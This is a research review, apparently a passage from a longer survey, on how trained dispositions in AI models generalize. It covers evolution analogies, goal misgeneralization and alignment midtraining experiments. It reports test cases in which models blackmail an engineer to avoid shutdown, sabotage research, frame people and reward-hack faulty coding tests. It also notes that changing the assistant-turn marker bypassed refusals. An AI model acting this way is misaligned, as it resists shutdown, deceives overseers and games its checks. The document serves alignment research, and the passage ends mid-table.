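Steven Byrnes agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training, but thinks a modified version of the evolution story is informative. His *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025) imagines a demigod called Ev who designed human brains 100,000 years ago. Ev wanted people to be good at passing on their genes, so she gave them sensible drives, such as a liking for sugar and an aversion to pain. She tested the design in Africa, adjusted it and left. When she returns in 2025, she finds ice cream, video games and people taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them.

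Ev stands for AI programmers, and a person's learning stands for AI training. This removes selection from the story, but it doesn't fully answer Pope's objection, because the people Ev meets in 2025 grew up in different conditions from those she tested.

The story has implications for each of the four features:

- **Tie to perception.** Byrnes thinks that, given time and technology, cultures often drift towards *reward hacking*, which means satisfying a drive more directly than its designer intended. Social drives have mostly escaped this so far, though Byrnes worries that AI companions will change that. A disposition that depends on a simple cue may therefore look reliable until a model is capable enough to produce the cue itself.
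- **Lifetime learning.** People created most of the conditions that would surprise Ev, by having ideas, keeping the good ones and building on them. An AI that can do this alone will also keep putting itself in situations that nobody has tested.
- **Social reinforcement.** Ev was absent, whereas developers can keep watching. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* (2025) calls the freedom that her absence left "slack", and suggests that the danger depends on how closely people supervise the learning. Byrnes doubts that people will be able to keep up with an AI that makes discoveries by itself.
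- **Abstractness of target.** A commenter on Byrnes's review argues that goals based on concepts should generalize further than goals based on sensory signals. But Byrnes notes that Ev never fixed a learned concept as a permanent goal, so human history can't show what happens when a developer tries to.

Optimists reply that people can judge things they can't do. Byrnes's example is that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one, and a model could learn that preference from him. This is a good reason to expect some dispositions to persist as a model becomes more capable. But it assumes that the model learned the preference rather than a habit of saying what its trainers liked.

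Human evolution is a reasonable source of hypotheses about AI, but we can't use it to estimate how large the effects will be. Only experiments on models can measure them, and those experiments need a clear counterpart in AI for each feature.

### What each feature corresponds to in a model

Suppose developers want a model to tell users about its own mistakes. The four features might then correspond to the following:

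| Human feature | Counterpart in a model | Example | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstractness of target | Whether training teaches a principle or only examples | "Don't leave people with a false impression", or a thousand conversations in which an assistant admits a wrong sum | A model already has many concepts when developers instil the disposition, but genes must act before the brain has learned any |
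| Lifetime learning | Knowledge the model gains on its own after learning the disposition | Finding out through practice which mistakes users notice | People's inborn rewards keep operating as they learn, while a released model may only keep notes, with no change to its weights |
| Social reinforcement | Continuing feedback from trainers, users and other AI agents | Ratings for admitting a mistake | A trainer's rating can change the weights, while a user's thanks may affect only one conversation, and a model may not want approval as people do |
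| Tie to perception | Dependence on surface features of the prompt | Admitting mistakes only when the prompt contains the word "check" | Genes specify the sweet receptor, but a model learns its cues and further training can replace them |

The comparison between evolution and AI training is probably weakest for abstractness. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* argues that training an AI is more like breeding dogs than like natural selection, because breeders and developers both choose the conditions and the behaviour they reward. But a dog's genes can't contain a concept such as "what people would want from an ideal companion species". A language model can learn that concept, and developers can at least partly connect it to the model's behaviour. Alex Turner's argument that genes can't locate learned concepts may therefore barely apply to AI, and abstract dispositions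 could be much easier to instil in models than in people.

The essay includes the caveat that a model can have a concept without being motivated by it. Dog breeding is also an incomplete comparison because no breeder has had to find out how a dog would behave if it became more powerful than its owner.

### Three changes that a disposition might survive

Saying that a disposition "generalizes" can mean that it survives a new situation, further training or a capability gain. A forager who tasted diet cola for the first time would be in a new situation. A child who grows up drinking it receives different training. A society that learns to manufacture it has gained a capability.

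A new situation changes the model's inputs but not its weights, as when an assistant that learned to admit errors in arithmetic starts writing legal contracts. Further training changes the weights, and could weaken the assistant's tendency to admit errors even if every later prompt looks familiar. A capability gain gives the model new options, perhaps including ways to hide mistakes it couldn't have hidden before.

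These changes can occur together. Training a model to write software changes its weights and makes it more capable, while giving it a web browser makes it more capable without changing its weights. Developers usually train a larger model separately and instil the disposition again, so comparing models of different sizes shows whether the same method works at both sizes, not whether one model's disposition persisted as that model grew.

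### Measuring how much remains

A useful measure has to separate the disposition that developers instilled from whatever the model would have done anyway. This requires a control model, which gets the same training except for the part meant to instil the disposition. *Retention* is then

retention = (trained − control, after the change) / (trained − control, before the change)

In an invented example, the trained model admits its mistakes in 80 percent of tests and the control in 30 percent. After both learn to write software, the figures are 60 and 35 percent. Retention is (60 − 35) / (80 − 30), or 0.5. Comparing the trained model only with its earlier self would give 60 / 80, or 0.75, which overstates the disposition's durability.

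Retention can also be low when nothing has gone wrong. If the later training teaches both models to be careful, they might end up at 85 and 75 percent. Retention would be only 0.2, even though the trained model admits mistakes more often than before. Researchers should therefore report the original percentages too. They should not use the formula when the starting difference is tiny, because dividing by 1 or 2 percentage points can produce almost any result.

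The estimate also needs a margin of error. With 400 independent tests of each model at each stage, the 95 percent interval for the first example runs from roughly 0.35 to 0.65. That interval covers only chance variation in the tests, and models with the same training might also differ, so researchers would need to repeat the training several times.

### Four predictions that could fail

The predictions below apply the reasoning about human drives to trained AI. In each, the models being compared have the same score before the change, and a difference in retention of less than 0.1 counts as no difference.

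| Feature | Prediction | What a critic would expect |
|---|---|---|
| Principle or example | Models that learned a principle and the reasons for it retain more than models that learned only from examples | Examples work at least as well, because principles mainly teach a model what to say about honesty |
| Knowledge gained alone | Practice raises retention if the model learns whether it misled anyone, and lowers it if the model sees only ratings | Practice lowers retention either way, because a more knowledgeable model finds more ways around the disposition |
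| Continuing feedback | Retention is higher when the people rating the model can check the facts than when they only read its answers | Both kinds of rater preserve the disposition equally well |
| Surface features | After a change in the style of prompts, models that trained on one style retain less than models that trained on many | Both retain the same amount, because they learned the same concept |

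Critics persuaded by Pope might expect high retention in every group, while those persuaded by Yudkowsky and Soares might expect all four features to help in ordinary tests but none to help once a model has much better options.

### An experiment that separates the features

Abstractness and dependence on learning went together in eleven of the twelve human drives, which makes their effects hard to separate. A factorial experiment avoids this problem by training models with every combination of features. Two versions of each of the four features give 16 combinations, so with three model sizes and three repeats of each, researchers would train 144 models. Half of the models that learned a principle would then practise on their own.

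The experiment could run as follows:

1. Developers teach the models to admit mistakes, using either a principle or examples, and either one style of prompt or many. At the smallest size, they adjust the amount of training until every version has the same score on familiar tests. They then use the same amounts at the larger sizes.
2. Some models practise new tasks and keep notes, while others don't. All of them receive ratings, either from people who can check the facts or from people who only read the answers.
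3. Researchers test separate copies of each model on unfamiliar tasks, after unrelated further training, and with new tools. Some tests should make admitting a mistake lower the model's rating, since those are the cases that Soares considers informative.

The control models would vary only in their prompts and in whether they practise. Their raters could score something unrelated that any reader can judge, such as brevity. The controls add 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 models, for a total of 180. Retention might exceed 1, because the ratings can create a disposition as well as preserve it. Adding a few models that get the ratings but skip the first step would make it possible to measure this effect.

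Training should also penalize an unadmitted mistake equally in every group. Otherwise one group might learn to be careless because its mistakes did little harm, which is the rival explanation for why sweet taste misfires.

A factorial design can also detect features that matter only in combination. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that practice raises retention from 0.6 to 0.7 when raters can check the facts and lowers it from 0.5 to 0.3 when they can't. Average retention would be 0.5 with practice and 0.55 without it, so a researcher who varied practice alone might conclude that it makes no difference.

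Repeating the experiments at three model sizes would show whether each feature matters more or less as models improve. If principles beat examples by 0.3 in the smallest models and by nothing in the largest, principles would be a poor basis for trusting the next generation. Mowshowitz objects that using experiments on current systems to learn about dangerously general ones assumes the conclusion. A trend across sizes only partly answers this, because it could still break when models gain a capability that none of the tested ones has.

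## Experiments on how an AI disposition is taught

Researchers have tested two of the four features, abstractness and dependence on surface cues, by varying how they train a system and then putting it in situations unlike its training. The earliest of these experiments used agents that played simple video games and learned everything from scratch, including what a coin looks like.

### Agents that ran past the coin

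In the game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, then moved it to random places. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. During training, going right had always earned the same reward as going to the coin. Langosco and colleagues compare this with human evolution.

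An agent that ignores the coin will often bump into it anyway. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59 percent of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent.

Each of Langosco and colleagues' agents had one network that chose moves and another that estimated how much reward would follow. The second network's estimates were highest near the wall at the end of the level, and a visible coin did not discernibly change them. Yet when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The two networks had learned different substitutes for the coin, so knowing what the second network rated most highly would not have predicted what the agent did.

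More varied training helped a great deal. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels largely fixed the problem. Shah and colleagues replicated the original result in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that agents trained with the coin at varying positions in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere.

Other tasks needed more variety in training. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was usually in one corner of a maze. With standard training, the mouse kept heading for the corner unless the cheese was elsewhere in about 10 percent of levels. The threshold was also about 10 percent for a task with keys and chests, and about 1 percent for one with cheese on a dish.

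They also proved that rare exceptions may not be enough to teach the right goal. Suppose each maze is worth at most 1 point, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1 percent of mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner then scores, on average, at most 0.01 points per maze less than a perfect one. If training can stop within 0.01 of the best possible score, it can leave the mouse with the wrong goal. Mistakes that did little harm may have let sweet taste misfire in the same way.

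Abdel Sadek and colleagues then tried a training method that looks for and repeats levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score. Those tend to be the levels where the cheese and the corner are in different places. With this method, 1 percent of such levels was enough in the corner task. But in the task with keys and chests, one version did worse than standard training because its estimate of the best possible score was wrong.

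It can also be hard to tell which cue an agent has learned. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to reach a yellow line, then offered them a red line and a yellow gem. The agents chose the gem 89 percent of the time, which looks like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents on a simpler version and found a different explanation. Agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow appears in both the red and green channels. Many agents had apparently learned to find the line in only one of those two channels. Given a green line and a yellow gem, some chose the line and others the gem, although their training differed only in its random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels.

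The behavior of these agents fits the prediction that training on one kind of situation ties a disposition to surface features. But they are poor evidence about abstractness because, unlike language models, they started without any concepts that a developer could have used to teach them.

### Good conduct with and without reasons

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own, sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The safety training for Claude 4 had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, but in these tests the model acted on its own and used tools such as email.

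In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of fixing this, mostly by further fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4. Their main measure was the average rate of misaligned acts across three tests, in which the model could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Amounts of training data are given in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

| Further training | Tokens | Misaligned acts |
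|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good conduct | About 30 million | 15% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with good conduct and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first two datasets come closest to a comparison between examples and reasons. They used similar dilemmas, and the assistant resisted temptation in every conversation. Some of the datasets differed in size, but the results were similar when the researchers cut each to 8,000 conversations. The researchers had turned off the model's separate private reasoning, so the reasoning was part of the visible answer.

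The answers differed in more than their reasoning, though. To get the better ones, the researchers added instructions while generating them and removed the instructions before training. The most successful instructions were to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception, respect rules and defer to people on final decisions. The resulting answers may therefore have shown better values and judgement as well as giving more reasons. A cleaner experiment would keep what the assistant does in the better answers but replace its reasons with irrelevant text of the same length.

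In the advice dataset, a user could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or evading oversight, and the assistant offered advice. The assistant was not tempted and had no tools to misuse, so the conversations looked much less like the tests. Yet 3 million tokens of advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit that looked for many kinds of misconduct. The audit result matters more than the reduction in data, because a model trained on imitations of a test may learn little beyond how to pass it.

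But these datasets differed in topic, format, quantity and how the researchers wrote the answers, so this comparison can't show that an abstract lesson works better than a concrete one. How the answers were written mattered a lot. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model still misbehaved 19 percent of the time, hardly better than with no further training. Rewriting could have helped by adding reasons, correcting bad advice or making the answers more consistent, and each explanation would imply something different about the role of abstractness.

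Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. This reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 percent in one test, although the stories weren't about blackmail and many described ordinary difficult conversations. The stories narrated the characters' thinking, but the researchers are unsure whether that was necessary or whether any stories about kind, ethical AIs would have worked.

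### Explaining the rules before giving examples

The best evidence that an explanation can change how far a model generalizes from examples comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two copies of Llama 3.1-8B, a small language model, each on documents about a different *model spec*, a statement of how a model should behave. Both specs endorsed the same tastes in cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie, but one explained them by a preference for affordable things and the other by a preference for American things.

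Both copies were then fine-tuned on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first tended to choose cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions. Since the conversations were the same, the difference must have come from the documents. The effect was weaker in models trained on the documents without the cheese conversations.

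Li and colleagues next tried the method on misconduct like that in Anthropic's tests. They wrote a spec about self-preservation and protecting one's goals. It explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew on Buddhist ideas of impermanence. They trained models on documents about the spec, then on short conversations that followed it. In the tests, each model worked as a company's email agent, discovered that it might be replaced, and could leak data or endanger an employee.

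| Training | Misaligned acts, Qwen2.5-32B | Misaligned acts, Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before either stage | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning, no documents | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

The combination worked far better than either stage alone. For Qwen2.5-32B, adding the documents had about the same effect as using 40 times more conversations, though that comparison leaves out the 41 million tokens in the documents themselves. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B came close to zero misconduct without any documents, so only a harder test could show whether the documents still add anything.

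The tests differed in form from the conversations, but they were about self-preservation, which the spec discussed. So they are weaker evidence of generalization than the cheese experiment, in which the fine-tuning never mentioned art or politics.

In a further experiment, Li and colleagues compared reasons with more detailed rules. They used three versions of the spec, all with the same five rules. One gave the rules alone, one added the values behind them, and one added many narrower rules until it was as long as the version with values. Each version had the same amount of training data. Both additions reduced misconduct, so detailed rules are a serious alternative to explanations. Reasons worked better against one failure, in which a model reinterprets its safety rules to justify harm. Qwen2.5-32B did this 20 percent of the time with the five rules alone, 12 percent with the narrower rules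 added and 2 percent with reasons added. The figures for Qwen3-32B were 6, 2 and 0 percent.

### Where teaching principles has worked less well

Other developers have had mixed results with documents. In 2026, a team at Google DeepMind adapted the Anthropic methods to Gemini 3 Flash and chose four safety tests that differed from the training conversations, for instance by adding tools or a persistent, manipulative user. Fine-tuning on conversations that showed good traits improved the results on all four. Midtraining on documents improved most of them, but only after weeks of failed attempts, many of which badly damaged the model's other abilities. Early versions could list their intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation, which fits the criticism that principles mainly teach a model what to say.

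OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a largely negative result in March 2026. One model about the size of o4-mini trained on 230,000 documents in which fictional AIs chose to behave well, and another trained on documents in which they behaved badly. Both then trained on mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training. The first model gave better answers to multiple-choice questions similar to the documents. On more realistic chat tests, the two usually behaved about equally well, and on tests of agents neither differed on average from a model trained without such documents.

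These documents described fictional AIs and often explained their choices, so reasons alone are evidently not enough. But OpenAI left out conversations that show the model itself acting on the principle, a step that mattered in Li and colleagues' work. The combination also has limits. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of conflicting examples could override midtraining, and that its effects carried over only weakly to rules that fine-tuning never demonstrated.

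A disposition can also generalize widely without explanatory documents. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI rewarded a model for traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations. These conversations made up a small part of its reinforcement learning. The model did better on 44 of 53 benchmarks than one that had the same amount of training without them. When the researchers used only conversations about health, the model also improved on tests of deception and of cheating to earn a reward. When they left out conversations about health and science, it still improved on health.

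This counts against the idea that a model must read about a principle before it can apply it widely. But the rewards were for broad traits, and the scenarios put those traits under pressure, so it doesn't show that narrow examples are enough. One of the traits was the ability to explain one's own thinking, so the training may have rewarded reasons as well as conduct.

### Names, formats and opening lines

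Even a disposition that seems to rest on a principle can depend on a detail as small as a name. In one of Kutasov and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4 had the chance to sabotage cancer research, and it did so much less often when the scenario called the AI Claude than when it used another name chosen at random. The researchers take this as a sign that the model had attached some of its good conduct to the character called Claude. If so, the name partly triggered that conduct, much as sweetness triggers hunger.

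They also added tool descriptions, which the model never needed, and longer, more varied background instructions to some reinforcement learning tasks, without changing the users' requests. Test scores then improved somewhat faster during training. This supports the prediction that varied prompts help, although the tools and instructions changed together, so their effects can't be separated.

Models sometimes apply a disposition too broadly. Google DeepMind's team wrote examples to teach Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was vague. Each example looked sensible, but the model learned to ask all the time, even in reply to "What is 1+1?" In another experiment, the team removed conversations in which the assistant began by validating the user's feelings. The retrained model opened that way in 20 percent of its answers, down from 26 percent, but was no better or worse at resisting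 users' delusions. Evidently, a model can learn a stylistic habit and a useful disposition from the same examples without one depending on the other.

Fine-tuning a model on insecure code or harmful medical advice can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects, which is called *emergent misalignment*. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) examined the activations, or internal activity, that 822 test prompts produced in models before this fine-tuning. The further a prompt's activations were from the average for the training prompts, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's response to it tended to be. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation was −0.73. (A rank correlation compares only the order of items on two measures, and −1 would mean exactly opposite orders.) The researchers used the layer of each network that gave the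 best correlation, which somewhat inflates the figure, but many other layers showed the same pattern.

The researchers then changed the format of some datasets but kept the content, for example by turning bad medical advice into computer code that gave the same advice. On average, the new format cut the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5 percent. So large a drop would be unexpected if a model learned the same concept from any style of prompt. But much of the effect survived, so the models had not learned only a response to format.

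### Which values spread together

Developers would find it useful to know before training which other values a new disposition will affect. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution and trained separate models on 49 of them, one value each. They did this with four base models and two training methods. One method used pairs of answers in which one answer fit the value better, and the other used examples of good answers. They then tested each model on all 66 values, using 11,188 scenarios in which two values conflicted.

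For each pair, they calculated how much training on the first value changed the model's support for the second. If *a* is the support before training and *a′* the support after it, both between 0 and 1, the score is

(*a′* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) if support rises, and (*a′* − *a*) / *a* if it falls

For example, a rise from 0.60 to 0.70 scores 0.25 because it closes a quarter of the remaining gap to 1, while a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 scores −0.25 because it removes a quarter of the original support.

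Liu and colleagues then tried to predict these scores without using the trained models. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values, measured with a standard text-comparison model, barely predicted them (rank correlation 0.05). They got better predictions by running each base model on answers that followed a value and answers that opposed it, and recording the difference in its activations. Similarity between these differences had a correlation of 0.45 with the scores. The highest possible correlation was about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while honesty might affect tact more than tact affects honesty.

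A correlation of 0.45 leaves most of the variation unexplained, so it isn't reliable enough to rule out a harmful side effect, but it is much higher than 0.05. Part of the improvement came from looking at behaviour, since the same text-comparison model did much better when it compared sample answers instead of descriptions.

The activations also helped predict how well values work together. Liu and colleagues trained 64 models on sets of six values each, then inserted an answer that violated those values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models returned more reliably when the six values had similar activations (a correlation of 0.43). Similarity between the values' descriptions was not significantly correlated with how reliably models returned (0.12).

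This makes it risky to judge how abstract a disposition is from its wording. A model might learn "act with integrity" as a handful of stock phrases and "don't tell white lies" as part of a wider habit of honesty, even though the first sounds more general. Liu and colleagues cite an experiment in which training models to be warm made them more sycophantic and less accurate, although warmth sounds harmless. The abstractness codes for the twelve human drives have the same weakness, because they are based on short descriptions such as "avoiding infection".

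Two values can spread to each other without being abstract, however. A more direct measure of a disposition's reach would be its average effect on all the values the model wasn't trained on. Researchers could then check whether values that people rate as abstract reach further than concrete ones. They would need a wider selection of values than Liu and colleagues used, because that study kept only values that a single reply could clearly follow or violate. This excluded some of the most abstract parts of the constitution, such as weighing competing priorities in proportion to their importance.

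## Experiments on what later training and other agents do to a disposition

Developers usually keep training a model after it has the disposition they want, teaching it mathematics, programming and conversation. Companies then deploy it alongside other AI agents. The predictions about lifetime learning and social reinforcement concern this later period, when new rewards or contact with other agents may preserve or replace the disposition.

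### The charter and the cheapest crew

Baines and colleagues tested midtraining in an invented world where an AI dispatcher assigns trading crews to voyages. Under a charter, a crew qualifies for a voyage if it has enough skill and has made fewer than three voyages that week. Among the crews that qualify, those with the fewest voyages that year come first. The charter never mentions price, whereas a dispatcher who cared only about profit would hire the cheapest crew.

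The researchers trained copies of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents. One copy's documents described dispatchers who follow the charter, and another's described dispatchers who maximize profit. The researchers then trained both copies on 8,192 examples of the task in which the charter's crew was also the cheapest, so the examples fit both motives. In tests where the motives led to different choices, the charter-trained model chose the charter's crew 90 percent of the time, and the profit-trained model chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time.

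The researchers then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 percent) changed to favour profit over the charter. The charter-trained model now chose the charter's crew only 13 percent of the time. The opposite change cut the profit-trained model's preference for the cheapest crew from 92 to 46 percent.

Two percent of the examples favoured profit and the other 98 percent fitted either motive, so every example that could distinguish the motives favoured profit. This imbalance doesn't fully explain why the documents lost influence. They also had less influence when a tenth of the examples favoured the charter and another tenth favoured profit than when all the examples were ambiguous.

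In conversation, the charter-trained model still described and endorsed the charter about as readily as before, so a developer who only asked about its principles would not have noticed that its response to price had changed. After the 164 profit examples, it chose the charter's crew less and less as that crew became more expensive, whereas after purely ambiguous examples it kept choosing that crew even as the price rose.

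Baines and colleagues also tested rules that models had read about but never practised. This time every fine-tuning example followed the seven-clause charter, but only five of the clauses affected the choices. Reading the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19 to 53 percent in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26 to 37 percent in a smaller model, Gemma 3 27B. The gains shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed dispatchers applying those two clauses. In a separate experiment with a made-up programming language, fine-tuning on four rules made models worse at following four others that they had only read about.

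Reinforcement learning weakened the charter's influence even though the rewards did not contradict it. In a version of Gemma 4, the documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the model learned from ambiguous examples, but by only 8 points when it learned from rewards on the same ambiguous task without writing out its reasoning. Models that did write out their reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew. Comparing prices may be an easier way to find the rewarded answer by trial and error than working through the charter, which would fit Yudkowsky and Soares's view of what training strengthens.

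Most of these conditions had only one training run, and AI companies may have better methods for writing documents.

### Compassion after ordinary training

Later training can also weaken a disposition that it doesn't address. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose compassion for animals because standard alignment training largely leaves it out. They trained one copy of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on about 2,500 documents that linked concern for animals with good results, and another on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. They then gave both copies ordinary assistant training and tested how well the copies reasoned about animal welfare.

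| Ordinary training examples | Score after documents | Score after questions and answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 40.4% |
| 2,500 | 47.9% | 41.7% |
| 5,000 | 52.2% | 51.7% |

The advantage of documents shrank from 36 points to 6 and then to almost nothing, at first because the document-trained copy got much worse. But between 2,500 and 5,000 examples, both copies improved and the other one caught up. The document-trained copy's training included far more text about animals, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether documents are a better format.

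A follow-up study, *Helpfulness Hurts* (Seawell, Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026), tested whether the subject of the later training matters. The researchers started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that had been trained on 3,000 documents about compassion for animals. They then trained two copies on 5,000 further examples each, one on general assistant tasks, such as brainstorming and answering questions, and the other on programming. On 30 English test questions, the model scored 60.2 percent before the further training. The copy trained on assistant tasks scored 35.7 percent, and the copy trained on programming scored 65.2 percent, which was not significantly different from the starting score.

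One question came from a farmer whose land had been overrun by several hundred wild horses. The helpfulness-trained model recommended culling and fencing, and estimated the cost per horse. The coding-trained model also suggested culling, but it discussed the difficulty of killing horses humanely and mentioned fertility control and adoption.

Seawell and colleagues suspect that helpfulness training alters the same parts of the network that represent compassion, while coding mostly uses other parts, but they did not look inside the models to check. Another possible explanation is social reinforcement. People who rate an assistant's answers seldom reward an unrequested remark about animal suffering, so training on their preferences could discourage such remarks even if nobody objects to compassion.

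Reinforcement learning lowered the scores further, to 15.4 percent with helpfulness tasks and 30.3 percent with coding. Reinforcement learning on coding did not preserve compassion as well as training on coding examples had. The helpfulness and coding groups used different reward models (the automatic judges that score answers), so the difference in their scores might not come from the subject of the tasks.

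There are other reasons for caution:

- The helpfulness examples contained errors and poorly written answers. After training on them, the model also did worse on control questions, where the right response is to show no concern for things that can't feel. Its score on those fell from 56 to 22 percent, which suggests more general damage.
- Without a third subject, such as mathematics, nobody can tell whether helpfulness training is unusually harmful or coding unusually harmless.
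- No model skipped the compassion documents and then got the same later training, so it is impossible to calculate retention. The helpfulness examples might have lowered any model's score.

Thirty questions is also a small sample, but the gap appeared again on 84 questions in other languages, where the model scored 22.9 percent after helpfulness training and 48.6 percent after coding training. The subject of later training probably matters, at least for this small model.

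### Values from the beginning of pretraining

The animal documents were introduced after pretraining, when a model has already formed most of its concepts. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) introduced values from the start of pretraining. They inserted short first-person comments into about a tenth of the documents in a pretraining collection. Another model generated the comments to express the values in a constitution, so the new model was trained on many examples of a document followed by a principled reaction to it.

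The largest models had 3 billion parameters and trained on 500 billion tokens. Some trained on the comments throughout pretraining, others trained on the same comments only near the end, and all then got the same assistant training. Models trained on the comments from the start followed the constitution more closely and chose fewer harmful options in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. Late exposure did not improve choices in the dilemmas, but it worked at least as well as early exposure against *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests.

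To see what would last, the researchers trained the finished assistants on 60,000 examples about chemistry. All the models then did worse on the constitution and the dilemmas, but those with early exposure kept their lead. On one test, the success rate of jailbreaks rose from about 2 percent before the chemistry training to between 20 and 60 percent after it, and early exposure gave no clear protection. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples largely restored both the values and the resistance to jailbreaks.

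Refusals also depended more on surface features than values did. When the researchers changed the marker that introduces the assistant's turn, the models stopped refusing many harmful requests, but their answers to the value questions hardly changed. Refusal may be partly a response to the familiar format of a conversation, which would tie it closely to perception.

Early exposure to the comments gave an advantage in the dilemmas only when the assistant training used answers in the same style. The model therefore had to learn that the assistant was the character who made the comments. Once it had, some values carried over without further examples. When Minder and colleagues removed every assistant example that cited a particular article of the constitution, models with early exposure still cited that article 21 percent as often as usual, while models without the comments never cited it.

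As with sibling aversion, the timing of the learning matters in these results. But the models were small, and the researchers inferred the models' values from the probabilities they assigned to listed options, not from their behavior. Minder and colleagues also leave open whether the values would survive reinforcement learning.

### Why changed opinions did not change what rewards taught

A coding model can often earn a reward by making the tests pass without solving the problem. Models that learn this kind of reward hacking sometimes misbehave in unrelated ways too, another example of emergent misalignment. *Inoculation prompting* can prevent this wider misbehavior. Developers tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable in this case, then leave the instruction out when people use the model.

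In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tried to achieve the same thing beforehand by training Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. Afterwards, every measure of the model's opinion had shifted as intended. The model spoke well of reward hacking, defended it in debates and judged its own hacks more favourably.

The researchers then rewarded the model for passing tests on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, and it learned to hack nearly every time. They scored its misconduct on ten measures, including deceiving users, blackmail and framing a colleague. Average scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs with the documents and from 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. The documents apparently increased the model's misconduct, because if they made no difference, the four runs that used them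 would have the four highest scores only once in 126 times. Inoculation prompting, by contrast, kept the scores of models without the documents close to those of models that had never learned to hack.

According to Jose and Stastny, the documents failed because they had to override an existing link, presumably formed in pretraining, between cheating on tests and other bad behaviour. About 200 million tokens of documents changed the model's statements about hacking but did not override the link, and may have strengthened it by mentioning hacking so often.

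To test this explanation, they wrote documents that made a new association between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences. A model that was trained on these documents and then learned to hack gave far more consequentialist answers to moral questions. Neither the documents alone nor learning to hack alone had a comparable effect. Documents can therefore influence what a model learns from later rewards, at least when no older association competes with them.

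O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, also had some success with a new association. They invented a word for a mode in which AIs may behave badly, and used documents to teach it to a model with 120 billion parameters. They then trained the model to give risky advice, with prompts that put it in that mode. Outside the mode, it gave risky advice 21 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent for a model that had seen the same prompts but not the documents. The model taught the word still picked up harmless habits from the same examples, such as answering in German.

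However, the method did not work reliably on versions with 30 billion and 550 billion parameters. Prompts that resembled the training prompts could also bring back the bad behaviour without the invented word. Inoculation prompting was better at preventing risky advice. It therefore seems easier to establish a new association than to replace an old one, but the new association isn't dependable.

*Shallow Beliefs* also bears on the prediction about learning from experience. When the reward depended only on passing tests, practice made the model better at passing them dishonestly. Models trained on problems without the loopholes were less misaligned, whether or not they had read the documents. Removing the loopholes helped more than changing the model's opinion of hacking, but one model and one set of coding problems can't show how general this is.

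### When document training survives

Other evidence suggests that what models learn early in training can be hard to remove. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that models resist further training and tend to revert to what they learned in pretraining. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of documents about Claude's constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. Anthropic also reports that model spec midtraining still helped after later fine-tuning on 1,250 to 80,000 examples.

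Much of the disagreement disappears once we compare what the later training taught:

| Later training | Relation to the disposition | What remained |
|---|---|---|
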